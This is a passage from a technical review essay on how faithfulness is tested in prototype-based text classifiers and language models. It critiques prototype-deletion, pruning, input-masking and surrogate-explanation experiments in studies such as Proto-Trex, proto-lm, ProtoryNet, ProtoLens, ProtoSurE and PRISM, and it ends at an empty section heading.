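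The top prototype may have contributed a great deal even though deleting it lowered accuracy only slightly. The small drop means only that, for most reviews, the gap between the classes was wider than the top prototype's contribution to it, or that corrected labels offset most of the new errors. Other prototypes of the same class may have contributed enough to keep the label, whether they were near-copies of the top prototype or ten quite different prototypes that all happened to favor the right class.

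The published deletions always include the top prototype, so they don't show how accurate the classifier would be if it lost only the second and third. Deleting just those two would test this. If accuracy stayed close to 80 percent, the top prototype would be enough to produce many of those labels without the other two. If accuracy fell almost as far as it does after all three deletions, the top prototype would add little that the other two don't.

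Fanconi and colleagues also use three prototypes when they highlight important words. Their method looks for the words that matter most to a review's similarity to the three prototypes that contribute most to its label. If they ranked prototypes the same way for the deletions, the last row of the table shows the effect of deleting those same three. Deleting them would then change the label of most reviews, so the highlighting at least starts from prototypes that together affect the label.

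### The same test after different training

Fanconi and colleagues repeated the deletions on five more models, each trained without one term of the loss. The clustering term pulls each training text towards a prototype, and the separation term pushes texts away from prototypes of other classes. The distribution term keeps every prototype near some training text. The diversity term pushes prototypes of the same class apart, and the weight penalty discourages large class weights.

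| Left out of training | 0 deleted | 1 deleted | 2 deleted | 3 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 82.46 | 80.16 | 62.15 | 27.89 |
| clustering | 82.56 | 58.03 | 38.91 | 29.61 |
| separation | 83.37 | 66.94 | 40.11 | 23.10 |
| distribution | 82.99 | 82.70 | 78.77 | 57.21 |
| diversity | 82.41 | 80.21 | 56.49 | 25.11 |
| weight penalty | 82.51 | 79.59 | 55.20 | 25.16 |

Before any deletion, these models' accuracies lie within one point of each other. After one deletion they differ by up to 25 points, and after three, by up to 34. The results of a deletion test therefore depend on the particular model and its training, and we should be slow to generalize from one model's results to prototype classifiers as a whole.

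Leaving out clustering has the largest effect on the first deletion, which then causes a drop of 24.5 points instead of 2.3. The model trained without clustering loses more than the full model when its top one or two prototypes are deleted, but the two are nearly level after three deletions. Fanconi and colleagues interpret these results backwards when they write that the full model relies more on its top two prototypes and that a model trained without clustering may rely on many.

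The distribution loss has the opposite effect. Without it, the model keeps 78.77 percent accuracy after two deletions and 57.21 percent after three. Fanconi and colleagues conclude that this term is unnecessary, because the model does no worse without it when no prototypes are deleted. They suspect that the code implements the term too strictly, since it requires each prototype to lie close to some text in every training batch of 128, not just somewhere in the training set. Dropping the term may be reasonable for accuracy, but it makes short explanations less complete. Three prototypes decide most labels in the full model but far fewer in the model without the term, so a list of three would leave out more of what determines the label.

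The result for separation is consistent with the arithmetic. If training no longer pushes texts away from prototypes of the other class, those prototypes will tend to be more similar to the texts and so add more to the rival logit. This shrinks the gap between the logits, so deleting a single prototype closes it more often. Fanconi and colleagues similarly conclude that separation keeps the classes apart.

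Accuracy after two prototypes are deleted is 62.15 percent with the diversity term in the loss and 56.49 percent without it. The paper takes this as a sign that the prototypes have learned different aspects of their class. But near-copies, which the diversity term is meant to prevent, also protect a model against deletion, so the higher accuracy could come from either diverse prototypes or near-copies. Measuring how similar the prototypes are to each other would be a more direct check.

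The difference may also be too small to interpret. Fanconi and colleagues give a 95 percent interval of 80.98 to 84.33 for an accuracy of 82.65 percent on these reviews, which accounts only for the random choice of test reviews. Another training run could move the figures further, and the table of deletions has no error estimates. The gaps of more than 20 points for clustering and distribution are probably real, but I'd put much less weight on the smaller gaps for diversity and the weight penalty.

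### Percentages of a much larger set

Xie and colleagues tested proto-lm on four tasks and averaged the scores. In SST-2 and SST-5, the model sorts movie reviews by sentiment, into two classes and five classes respectively. In QNLI, it decides whether a sentence answers a question. In MNLI, it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

The paper presents the scores in a chart and describes the trends in words. Comp rose as larger shares of the most similar prototypes were deleted, and Suff fell as larger shares of them were kept. Deleting the least similar prototypes changed Comp relatively little, but keeping only those changed Suff a lot. The paper doesn't report how many labels flipped.

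This is the only one of the three studies with a comparison group, which is a strength, but the most and least similar prototypes differ in class as well as rank. Because of how proto-lm is trained, the most similar prototypes will mostly belong to the predicted class and the least similar to other classes. In three examples that Xie and colleagues print from a set of cancer abstracts, all nine of the most similar prototypes belong to the predicted class and all nine of the least similar belong to other classes.

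A hypothetical classifier has two classes with 500 prototypes each and uses proto-lm's starting weights, which are 1 for a class's own prototypes and −0.5 for the other class's. If a text has a similarity of 0.8 to every prototype of the predicted class and 0.2 to every prototype of the other class, the predicted class's logit is 500 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 500 × 0.2 = 350.

| Share deleted | Comp, most similar | Comp, least similar | Comp, random from the predicted class |
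|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 | −0.003 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.23 | −0.03 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 1.14 | −0.14 | 1.14 |

All the trends appear even though all prototypes of a class matter equally. Deleting more of the most similar prototypes lowers the logit further, while deleting the least similar ones has little effect. The last column shows that the ranking makes no difference, because deleting any 10 percent from the predicted class would have lowered the logit by the same amount. Real prototypes will not be this uniform, but the trends that Xie and colleagues describe would look much the same if they were. The trends alone therefore can't show that the model picked the right examples within a class.

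Averaging over tasks is another problem, because it can mix the deletion of some of a class's prototypes with the deletion of all of them. Suppose each model's prototypes were divided equally among the classes, and the ones nearest the input all belonged to the predicted class. Deleting the top 20 percent would then remove 40 percent of that class's prototypes in SST-2 and QNLI, 60 percent in MNLI and all of them in SST-5.

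The number of prototypes deleted may also not have matched the number in the explanation, since people in the user study saw only five. Xie and colleagues don't give the total number of prototypes for this test. If there were 1,000, the smallest deletion, 1 percent, removed ten prototypes, twice as many as people saw, and the largest removed 500. If there were 200, the smallest removed only two. If 500 prototypes of the predicted class contributed about equally, the five shown would supply 1 percent of the support for the label. To supply half of it, each of the five would have to contribute, on average, 99 times as much as each of the others. Deleting exactly the five that people saw would have avoided this mismatch.

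The user study can't show how much the top prototypes contribute to a decision. With five prototypes per text, workers reproduced 90 percent of the model's decisions on SST-2 and 92 percent on QNLI, compared with 42.3 and 48.7 percent when they saw random prototypes. But in the sample questionnaire, each matched review is shown with its label. A worker could copy the majority label and would match the model's decision whether those five prototypes had supplied half the logit or a hundredth of it. Here too, random prototypes from the predicted class would have made a fairer comparison.

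### Random prototypes of the same class

Neither accuracy experiment has a comparison group, so the reported drops in accuracy are hard to judge. For example, suppose a model has ten prototypes per class, each with a class weight of 1. If a review has a similarity of 0.8 to every prototype of the predicted class, that class's logit starts at 8.0 and drops by 0.8 with each deletion. The number of deletions needed to flip the label depends on how similar the review is to the other class.

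| Similarity to each prototype of the other class | Logits before deletion | Deletions needed to flip the label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 8.0 and 7.5 | 1 |
| 0.68 | 8.0 and 6.8 | 2 |
| 0.60 | 8.0 and 6.0 | 3 |

Suppose that 3.5 percent of reviews are like the first row, 28 percent like the second and 53 percent like the third, while the rest have wider gaps. Suppose also that the intact model labels 82.46 percent of reviews correctly in every group. Its accuracy after one, two and three deletions would be about 80, 62 and 28 percent. These are almost exactly the figures Fanconi and colleagues report, even though all prototypes of a class are equally important in this hypothetical model.

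Their model may not work that way. In the restaurant example from Proto-Trex, the four class weights shown ranged from 1.16 to 8.07, which is far from uniform, and a penalty on large weights tends to leave some prototypes with little weight. Still, a steep fall in accuracy can occur even if the ranking is meaningless. A control that deletes random prototypes of the predicted class would take little compute, since the similarities stay the same and only the final sum changes.

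If each prototype counts only towards its own class, deleting one of a class's prototypes at random would remove a fifth of that class's logit on average in Proto-Trex, and deleting three would remove 30 percent on average in the model of Fanconi and colleagues. Whether this changes the predicted label depends on the gap between that class's logit and the next highest, which neither group reports.

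### Deleting the vector or deleting the explanation

Koulogeorge and colleagues object that the proto-lm experiment leaves out the sentences people read, but this objection doesn't apply equally to all the experiments. In the SBERT version of Proto-Trex and in the model of Fanconi and colleagues, projection makes each prototype identical to its sentence's encoding, so deleting the vector deletes what people read. In the GPT-2 version of Proto-Trex, the sentence only approximates the prototype. The largest fall from deleting only a fully trained model's top prototype, 34.66 points, comes from this GPT-2 version, so the sentence people read doesn't exactly match what the experimenters removed.

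Koulogeorge and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, proto-lm is the only text model of this kind whose designers claim faithfulness at the level of whole examples. They overlook Proto-Trex, whose designers had deleted whole prototypes two years earlier and drawn the same conclusion.

In 2025, Koulogeorge and colleagues had versions of proto-lm with and without projection, but chose not to compare deletions in the two because they considered the scores meaningless when a prototype's vector and sentence differ. That seems too strict, since the scores still measure how much the prediction depends on the vector, even if they don't validate the sentence. The comparison could also have shown whether projection concentrates the contributions in fewer prototypes or spreads them across more.

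## Removing prototypes from the whole model, with and without retraining

An experimenter can permanently remove a prototype from the model, rather than deleting it separately for each text, and then measure accuracy on a whole test set. Many researchers retrain the remaining layers before measuring accuracy.

Permanently removing a prototype and retraining the model shows whether the other prototypes can support equally good predictions without it. This differs from deleting the prototype for one review, which shows whether that prediction used it.

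### How a model can use two prototypes and need neither

Suppose a classifier of restaurant reviews has two almost identical negative prototypes, N1 ("the food was terrible") and N2 ("terrible food"), and one positive prototype. N1 and N2 each have a class weight of 2, and the positive prototype has a weight of 3. A bad review has a similarity of 0.90 to N1, 0.88 to N2 and 0.70 to the positive prototype. The last column of the table gives the probability of the correct label, again with invented numbers.

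| Change to the model | Negative logit | Positive logit | p(negative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3.56 | 2.10 | 0.81 |
| remove N1 | 1.76 | 2.10 | 0.42 |
| remove N2 | 1.80 | 2.10 | 0.43 |
| remove N1, then raise N2's weight to 4 | 3.52 | 2.10 | 0.81 |
| remove N2, then raise N1's weight to 4 | 3.60 | 2.10 | 0.82 |
| remove both | 0 | 2.10 | 0.11 |

Removing either negative prototype flips the label, so the prediction used both. But the model needs only one of them if the final layer is retrained, because retraining can double the weight of whichever one is left, which almost exactly restores the prediction. If both are removed, retraining can't help, because with positive similarities and no bias, the only remaining prototype would favor the same class for every review.

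A prototype can also look unnecessary because it affects few texts. If it decides the label of 30 reviews in a test set of 10,000, and the model gets all 30 wrong without it, accuracy falls by only 0.3 points, which is easy to dismiss as noise.

### Dropping the prototypes that few sentences match

Hong, Baek and Wang (2020), in *Interpretable Text Classification Via Prototype Trajectory*, removed most of the prototypes from ProtoryNet, a classifier that works sentence by sentence. An encoder turns each sentence of a review into a vector. The model keeps the sentence's similarity to the closest prototype and sets its similarities to the others to zero. An LSTM, a network that reads a sequence in order, then processes these similarities sentence by sentence, and a few further layers turn its output into a label.

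ProtoryNet has no class weights that multiply similarities, so a prototype's contribution can't be calculated as similarity times weight. After a prototype is removed, any sentence that matched it matches the next most similar prototype instead. If no sentence in a review matched the removed prototype, the prediction for that review stays the same.

The pruning procedure has four steps:

1. Train the model with 200 prototypes.
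2. Count how often each prototype is the match for a sentence in a validation set, which is a set of texts kept out of training.
3. Remove every prototype whose share of the sentences is below a chosen threshold.
4. Freeze the encoder and the remaining prototypes, and train a new LSTM and new output layers.

In the model for Amazon reviews, 92 of the 200 prototypes matched no validation sentence. One prototype matched more than 40 percent of the sentences, while the least used of the other 107 matched less than 0.01 percent. A threshold of 0.5 percent removed all but 14 prototypes, and after retraining the model was as accurate as before. Hong and colleagues got similar results when they started with 100 or 400 prototypes. Accuracy held steady until the number of remaining prototypes dropped below a certain point, and then it fell.

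They repeated the pruning on six sets of reviews and looked for the smallest number of prototypes that kept the original accuracy.

| Reviews | Accuracy with 200 prototypes (%) | Prototypes left at the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB (movies) | 91.4 | 8 |
| Amazon (products) | 91.8 | 14 |
| Yelp (businesses) | 96.2 | 15 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (movies) | 88.1 | 23 |
| Hotels | 96.1 | 7 |
| Steam (games) | 92.4 | 17 |

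About 20 prototypes are therefore enough for each of these tasks, and a person can read 20 sentences in a minute or two. The 92 unused prototypes in the Amazon model had no effect on any prediction in the validation set, so removing them was bound to be harmless. The threshold also removed 94 others, and their removal is more informative because each had matched at least one sentence.

The threshold alone would allow those 94 prototypes to match almost half of all sentences together. Hong and colleagues describe frequencies that fall off rapidly, so the true share is probably much smaller. But even if only 5 percent of sentences matched a removed prototype, and they were spread at random, about 40 percent of ten-sentence reviews would contain at least one. The original model would have used removed prototypes to classify those reviews, and the retrained model would have classified them without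 those prototypes.

Hong and colleagues suspect that the surplus comes from their diversity term, which keeps prototypes a minimum distance apart. Once a few prototypes cover the sentences, the term pushes the others into regions with no sentences to match. If so, most of the surplus prototypes in ProtoryNet are unused, unlike N1 and N2, which were both used constantly.

The pruned models also kept an encoder that was trained alongside all 200 prototypes. According to Hong and colleagues, such an encoder can move sentences towards the prototypes they match, which is why a few prototypes can cover everything. The removed prototypes may have helped shape the encoder before they were dropped. This may not matter much on hotel reviews, where models that trained their encoder did well even when they started with few prototypes. Models with a frozen encoder did worse with so few.

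### How retraining hides what the original model used

Friedrich and colleagues removed one of the ten prototypes from a Proto-Trex model trained on Yelp reviews. The prototype's sentence was a complaint that begins "Horrible customer service". They then retrained the final layer, and accuracy went from 93.64 to 93.61 percent. As a control, they retrained the layer without changing any prototype, and accuracy stayed at 93.64 percent. They give a confidence interval of ±0.16 points for the same kind of model on Yelp, so the 0.03-point fall is indistinguishable from no change.

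They call this prototype influential in one place and redundant in another. Both can be true, as they were for N1, because four negative prototypes remained after the removal and could take over its role.

Retraining is not the only possible reason this result differs from the loss of more than ten points when Friedrich and colleagues deleted each movie review's top prototype. The two experiments also used different reviews and chose prototypes differently. The Yelp experiment removed the same negative prototype from every review, including positive reviews that hardly depended on it, while the movie experiment removed the prototype that mattered most to each review. Testing the Yelp model after the removal but before retraining would have shown how much retraining contributed.

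The restaurant example from Friedrich and colleagues shows how far retraining can shift the weights. They shortened several prototype sentences in that model and retrained the final layer. The prototype that begins "Incredibly delicious!!!" kept its full sentence, and its similarity to the review stayed at 0.84, but its class weight rose from 3.04 to 5.02. This raised its contribution from 2.55 to 4.22. The "great hidden gem" prototype had been the largest contributor at 4.20, but after retraining it was no longer among the top four. The four largest contributions added up to 8.77 before the change and 8.30 after it, so the support for the label hardly changed, but most of it now came from the "Incredibly delicious!!!" prototype.

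Unchanged accuracy after retraining is weak evidence about the original model, because the test compares two different models. The original may have relied on the removed prototype in a large share of its predictions. The two models may also give different labels. In a two-class task, two classifiers that are each right on 91.8 percent of reviews can disagree on up to 16.4 percent of them, if they make their errors on different reviews. Counting how many labels stayed the same would reveal any such disagreement.

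If accuracy were measured both before and after retraining, the initial drop would show how much the trained model depended on the removed prototype, and the recovery would show how much the remaining prototypes can compensate. A loss that remains after retraining is more informative than no loss, because it means the retrained layers could not make up for the removal using the remaining prototypes. The drop in accuracy beyond ProtoryNet's tipping point is a loss of this kind.

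### Training with more or fewer prototypes

Another way to look for redundancy is to train separate models with different numbers of prototypes, as Xie and colleagues did for proto-lm with between 100 and 1,400. Accuracy generally rose up to about 1,000 prototypes, then levelled off on some tasks and rose only slightly on others. Their encoder produces vectors with 1,024 dimensions, and they suggest that prototypes beyond that number add little.

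This argument would be exact for a classifier that measures similarity with dot products, because each logit would be a linear function of the input vector and 1,024 independent prototypes can already produce every such function. Proto-lm instead inverts distances, which isn't a linear operation, so more prototypes could still let it produce new functions. The plateau near 1,000 fits the explanation but may have other causes.

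*ProtoLens* (Wei and Zhu, 2025) reached its best accuracy with far fewer prototypes. The model picks out the span of text most relevant to each prototype and feeds the similarities into a logistic regression. It did best with 40 prototypes on IMDB, 50 on Amazon and Yelp, and 20 on hotel reviews. The number of prototypes a task seems to need therefore depends heavily on the model's design.

When each training text pulled in more of proto-lm's prototypes during training, more prototypes shared the same one and accuracy rose slightly. Xie and colleagues infer that the model doesn't need unique prototypes to make accurate decisions.

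That is reasonable if "unique" refers to the sentences. But in proto-lm, two prototypes with the same sentence can be different vectors and carry different information.

None of these comparisons involves removing prototypes from a trained model. A model trained with 400 prototypes learns a different set from one trained with 1,000. Even if the two were equally accurate, deleting 600 prototypes from the larger model might still reduce its accuracy.

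### Removing a training objective

Researchers use "ablation" to mean both removing a learned prototype and leaving out part of the training procedure. Wei and Zhu did the latter. They retrained ProtoLens without its diversity loss and, separately, without prototype alignment, which repeatedly moves each prototype towards the average of three similar training sentences.

| Reviews | Full training (%) | Without diversity loss (%) | Without alignment (%) |
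|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 90.3 | 88.2 | 88.6 |
| Amazon | 93.7 | 92.6 | 92.7 |
| Yelp | 96.2 | 93.1 | 94.3 |
| Hotels | 96.3 | 94.7 | 95.3 |
| Steam | 93.1 | 91.7 | 92.3 |

Accuracy fell on all five datasets, by 1.1 to 3.1 points without the diversity loss and by 0.8 to 1.9 points without alignment, so both parts of the training appear to help ProtoLens classify. Each version learned its own prototypes and kept all of them, so the drops are not evidence that any prediction depends on a particular prototype.

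The accuracies in the table can't show that both parts are essential for interpretability, as Wei and Zhu also conclude. When Fanconi and colleagues removed terms from their training loss, accuracy stayed within a point, but the effect of deleting the top prototypes changed greatly.

### Suppressing prototypes in models that generate text

The most recent work on removal without retraining, *Prototype Language Models*, introduces PRISM, a language model that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). PRISM is not a text classifier, so its results apply to the models above only by analogy, but its final step is similar enough to theirs to make the comparison useful.

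At each step PRISM compares its final internal vector, the hidden state, with every prototype and keeps a small number of the most similar ones, 16 in the standard small model. It multiplies each of these prototypes by its similarity and adds them up to approximate the hidden state. The part of the hidden state that this sum misses is the residual. An output matrix *W* then turns both parts into logits for all possible next tokens:

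logits = *W* · residual + sum over active prototypes of (similarity × *W* · prototype)

Each prototype therefore raises or lowers the scores of a fixed set of tokens. In one model trained on simple children's stories, a prototype raises the scores of "love", "care" and "kindness". The experimenter can suppress a prototype without any training by dropping or shrinking its term in the sum.

The residual equals the hidden state minus the sum of the active prototypes. If the program recalculates it after a prototype is removed, the residual grows by exactly the part that was removed, and the logits stay the same even without retraining. The experimenter therefore has to hold the residual constant, as the paper specifies.

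The paper measures the cross-entropy of the children's-story models when the entire prototype part or the entire residual is missing. Cross-entropy is higher when the model gives the actual next token a lower probability. "Closeness" is the paper's score for how near the prototypes lie to real training tokens, with a maximum of 1.

| Model | Cross-entropy | Rise without residual | Rise without prototypes | Closeness |
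|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard: 1,024 prototypes, 16 active | 1.251 | 0.636 | 8.076 | 0.987 |
| 8 active | 1.253 | 0.951 | 7.565 | 0.989 |
| 64 active | 1.246 | 0.196 | 8.935 | 0.987 |
| 4,096 prototypes | 1.252 | 0.569 | 8.412 | 0.823 |
| no clustering terms in training | 1.244 | 0.610 | 7.921 | 0.179 |

If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the standard model gives the actual next token a typical probability of 0.29. Removing the residual lowers this to 0.15, and removing the prototypes instead lowers it to less than 0.0001. The paper concludes that the prototypes carry most of the predictive computation. That is right for these models, but training makes this result likely because one term of the loss penalizes a large residual.

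In the last row, which omits the clustering terms, the vectors lie far from real training tokens and are hardly prototypes. Removing them still does almost as much damage as removing the standard model's prototypes. A large effect in this test therefore shows that the model uses the vectors, but not that they represent training examples.

The size of the set again made little difference, with cross-entropy staying between 1.249 and 1.252 as the number of prototypes grew from 512 to 4,096. A model that had first learned the same stories without prototypes, and was then given prototypes and trained further, reached a cross-entropy of 1.227, slightly better than the standard model's. PRISM depends on its prototypes once it has learned to predict through them, but a model can predict these stories well without them.

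Suppression can also target individual prototypes. The paper reports that this can remove unwanted behaviors from a model without further training and with no measurable loss in the quality of its text. The quality check is essential because suppressing enough prototypes would remove any behavior by ruining the text. If the behavior disappears and the text stays good, the model was using those prototypes for the behavior and didn't need them for most other text. As with classifiers, the natural control is to suppress randomly chosen prototypes that are equally active. Damage to rare kinds of text may still barely change an average quality score, just as the 30 reviews in 10,000 would barely change average accuracy.

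## Masking words of the input

Masking words of the input tests the encoder, which deleting prototypes can't do. The meaning of the result depends on how the experimenter picks the words. In some experiments people marked them, in others a search guided by the classifier's prototypes found them, and in the most recent ones a second model trained to imitate the classifier identified them.

### Words that people marked

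Friedrich and colleagues tested Proto-Trex on the movie reviews in ERASER, using the words that people had marked as the rationale.

| Model | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Marked words alone minus the rest alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.22 | −0.08 | 0.30 |
| SBERT, interactive | 0.21 | −0.08 | 0.29 |
| GPT-2 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| GPT-2, interactive | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

The last column is comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. The full-text probability cancels out, leaving the probability from the marked words alone minus the probability from the unmarked words. For SBERT the difference is 0.30. Its sufficiency is negative, so the unmarked words tended to lower the label's probability.

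Friedrich and colleagues conclude that their models are "generally faithful classifiers" because the human rationales agree with the model's internal ones. The scores suggest some agreement, at least for SBERT. But they don't measure whether the prototypes shown to people are faithful explanations, because neither formula uses the prototypes. If the program had displayed random training sentences instead of the top prototypes, every score in the table would be the same.

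An ordinary classifier could get similar scores. To compare accuracy, the researchers trained classifiers on the same language models without a prototype layer, and these reached 84.56 percent accuracy on movie reviews with SBERT and 87.05 percent with GPT-2. They did not score these classifiers on the same marked words, which would have shown whether the prototype layer made any difference.

The interactive versions provide a partial check. Their revised prototypes would give a reader different explanations, but comprehensiveness changed by only 0.01, as we would expect if the scores mostly reflect how the encoder treats the marked words.

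The test can also make a faithful explanation look unfaithful. Suppose a classifier had learned that reviews naming a famous director are usually positive, and its top prototypes were all sentences that name one. These prototypes would accurately show that the classifier relies on a spurious cue. But people would have marked the praise and not the name, so removing the marked words would hardly change the prediction. Agreement with human rationales is closer to what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility than to faithfulness.

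The scores are also hard to judge because the paper gives no intervals for them and doesn't compare them with scores for randomly chosen words. Friedrich and colleagues removed texts of more than 40 tokens from their datasets, but they don't explain how the models handled ERASER's movie reviews, most of which are far longer. If the program cut off the end of a long review, any marked words there never reached the model, so removing them could not have had any effect.

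GPT-2 scores lower than SBERT in this test, but it lost more than three times as much accuracy when the researchers deleted its top prototype. The two results are compatible. The GPT-2 version matches each prototype to the most similar group of words. In a hypothetical review, "superbly acted" might have a similarity of 0.90 to a positive prototype, and "a joy to watch" 0.86. If people marked only the first phrase, removing it would lower the best match only to 0.86 and barely change the prediction. Deleting the prototype would remove both matches. This may not be the reason for GPT-2's results, but it shows that a model can depend heavily on one prototype without depending on any particular phrase.

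Friedrich and colleagues present the two tests as complementary. The first links the marked words to the label, and the second links the prototype to the label. Neither test links the words to the prototype, because Friedrich and colleagues report no similarities for the shortened reviews.

### Words found through the prototypes

Fanconi and colleagues did make that link, with the method they use to highlight important words. It has four steps:

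1. Classify the review and find the three prototypes that contribute most to its label.
2. Remove each word in turn, encode what is left, and measure its similarity to those three prototypes. Permanently remove the word whose loss lowers the similarity most.
3. Repeat step 2 on the shortened review until ten words are gone.
4. Add up the total fall in similarity, and keep the smallest set of removed words that accounts for at least 75 percent of it.

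Those words are the rationale. An example, with invented text and similarities, is the review "Warm, funny and sharply written, though the plot is thin and the ending drags badly".

| Words removed so far | Last word removed | Similarity | Share of the total fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.80 | – |
| 1 | funny | 0.62 | 30% |
| 2 | warm | 0.47 | 55% |
| 3 | sharply | 0.38 | 70% |
| 4 | written | 0.33 | 78% |
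| 10 | thin | 0.20 | 100% |

The rationale consists of "funny", "warm", "sharply" and "written". These four words account for 78 percent of the fall in similarity but only 59 percent of the original similarity, because a similarity of 0.20 remained after ten removals. Fanconi and colleagues point out that the rule assumes removing ten words erases the similarity between any two texts. If ten removals had lowered the similarity only from 0.80 to 0.70, the method would still have highlighted a few words as the main reason for the match.

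The search is slow. For this 15-word review, the encoder has to process 105 shortened versions, and the researchers list the amount of computation as a limitation.

They then scored the selected words for comprehensiveness and sufficiency on short movie reviews. For comparison, they also scored a rationale network (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016), in which a selector picks words from the text and a predictor assigns the label from those words. The scores are in percentage points, with 95 percent intervals in parentheses.

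| Model | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fanconi and colleagues | 52.90 (51.79–54.12) | 2.63 (1.63–3.54) | 82.65 (80.98–84.33) |
| rationale network | 19.12 (18.20–20.01) | 5.81 (5.07–6.58) | 73.84 (71.97–75.75) |

The prototype model does better on both scores, and the intervals don't overlap. Even if the model had been 100 percent confident in every label, a fall of 52.90 points would leave the predicted class with an average probability of 47.10 percent, which is less than an even chance with two classes. The remaining words must therefore have favored the opposite label in many reviews. This can happen when, as in the example, removing the praise leaves mostly complaints. Deleting prototypes from only one class has the same effect.

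#### Are the two models comparable?

The table compares two complete systems, so it can't show that the prototype method is better at choosing words. The prototype model uses a BERT encoder and is almost nine points more accurate. It may also be more confident, which would give its confidence more room to drop when words are masked. A model that drops from 95 percent to 50 scores 45 points for comprehensiveness, while one that drops from 70 percent to 50 scores 20. The paper doesn't report either model's average confidence.

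It also doesn't report how many words each model selected. Removing more words usually lowers confidence further, so a difference in this number could explain part of the gap.

Masking the chosen words can also mislead if the rationale network's selector runs again on the remaining text. It may select a second set of words that supports the same label. Confidence would then fall very little, even though the first set had fully determined the original prediction. The small drop would mean that the review contained enough evidence for two rationales.

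Fanconi and colleagues acknowledge a weakness of rationale networks that Jacovi and Goldberg later identified. Because the selector and predictor train together, the selector can decide the label and signal it through the words it picks, for example "the" from positive reviews and "a" from negative ones. The predictor would need only those words, so the network would score very well on sufficiency. Beating such a network on sufficiency is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is faithful.

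#### Choosing by deletion and scoring by deletion

Even with a better baseline, the comprehensiveness score would have a circularity problem. The search picks words whose deletion lowers the review's similarity to the prototypes that contribute most. Because the class weights are positive, this also lowers the predicted class's logit, other things being equal. Comprehensiveness measures how far the probability of that class falls when the same words are deleted, so the method comes close to searching for a high score. The rationale network's selector learned instead to find words that are enough for the predictor.

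The results fit this objection. The prototype model leads by 33.8 points on comprehensiveness, which the search nearly optimizes, but by only 3.2 on sufficiency. The search never runs the selected words on their own, so the sufficiency score of 2.63 is the more independent evidence. It means the selected words alone gave almost the same average probability as the full review.

Despite this objection, the 52.90-point fall provides evidence of a connection from words to prototypes to label, which the test with human rationales could not provide. The search used only three of the 20 prototypes and did not use the class probability. If the labels had depended mostly on the other 17 prototypes, deleting the selected words could have lowered the three similarities and left the prediction nearly unchanged.

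It remains unclear whether those three prototypes matter. Prototypes of one class tend to resemble one another, so words that bring a review close to the top three probably also bring it close to the rest of the class. A good control would run the same search on the three prototypes of the predicted class that contribute least. If the selected words scored about 50 points again, they would be important to the label, but the choice of prototypes would have added nothing to the explanation.

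A second control would run the search on a model without prototypes, removing the word whose deletion most lowers the logit of the predicted class. A comparable comprehensiveness score would mean that the high comprehensiveness comes from searching by deletion. Fanconi and colleagues had trained such a model on the same BERT encoder to measure how much the prototype layer reduces accuracy. It reached 85.12 percent on these reviews, against 82.14 percent for the prototype version. Deleting the same number of random words is a control that takes less computation and would also show how much confidence the model loses simply because the shortened text is odd.

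Fanconi and colleagues overstate what their method does when they write that only it shows all the words behind a prediction. The 75 percent rule leaves out some words that affected similarity, and a fall in confidence can't rule out that other words mattered.

### Sentences chosen by an imitation of the model

Wei, Fazli and Zhu (2026), in *Making Sense of LLM Decisions*, use prototypes to explain a model that has none. Their system, ProtoSurE, is a surrogate, a small and readable model trained to give the same labels as a large language model (LLM). For each text, it works as follows:

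1. Split the text into sentences.
2. Turn each sentence into a vector with a text encoder. Words that influenced the LLM get extra weight, based on scores from a separate post-hoc method.
3. Measure the cosine similarity between each sentence and every prototype.
4. Multiply the similarities by class weights, and add up the results over all the sentences.

In the paper's example, a hotel review has one sentence each about a spotless room, helpful staff and a good breakfast. The sentence about the room has a similarity of 0.92 to a prototype about cleanliness, whose class weight is 0.95, so it adds 0.87 to the positive logit. The sentence about staff adds 0.70 and the one about breakfast adds 0.45. ProtoSurE's explanation would therefore be that the LLM called the review positive mainly because of the room.

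Training uses only texts and the LLM's labels for them, not the correct labels. The prototypes start as the centers of clusters of training sentences, and training then adjusts them. As in ProtoTEx, a reader sees the training sentence nearest to each prototype.

Wei and colleagues test the explanations by deleting sentences from the text and measuring how the prediction changes. They compare ProtoSurE with four post-hoc methods that score individual tokens. Occlusion masks each token in turn, SHAP averages a token's effect over many combinations of tokens, and Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT compare the text with a neutral input. The table gives averages over three LLMs and four tasks, and its last column shows the best average among the four other methods.

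| Metric | What it measures | Better | ProtoSurE | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | how often the surrogate gives the LLM's label | higher | 89.0% | – |
| Comprehensiveness | average fall in confidence as the top sentences are removed one after another | higher | 0.175 | 0.138 |
| Sufficiency | average fall in confidence when only the top sentences are kept | lower | 0.130 | 0.151 |
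| Decision flip fraction | share of sentences removed before the label changes | lower | 0.700 | 0.722 |
| Decision flip, top sentence | share of texts whose label changes when the top sentence is removed | higher | 0.165 | 0.132 |
| Deletion rank correlation | match between a sentence's importance score and the effect of removing it alone | higher | 0.100 | 0.092 |
| Insertion rank correlation | how steadily confidence rises as sentences are put back | higher | 0.335 | 0.327 |

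The first two ProtoSurE figures are recalculated from the individual results because the paper's averages, 87.4 percent and 0.192, don't match those results.

ProtoSurE has the best average in every row, but several of its leads are small, and the paper gives no intervals and no scores for random sentences. The absolute values are more informative than the ranking of methods. A rank correlation is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, so a deletion correlation of 0.100 means that ProtoSurE's ranking hardly predicts which single sentence most affects the LLM's prediction. Removing the top-ranked sentence changed the label of about one text in six. One reason may be that many texts repeat their evidence, so that an encyclopedia entry about an animal, for example, is still about an animal after it loses a sentence.

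The way Wei and colleagues average comprehensiveness also shrinks the differences between methods. The average includes the value with no sentences removed, where the fall is zero for every method, and the value with all sentences removed, where every method gives the same result. For a review of two sentences, only one of the three values can differ between methods.

#### Results by model and task

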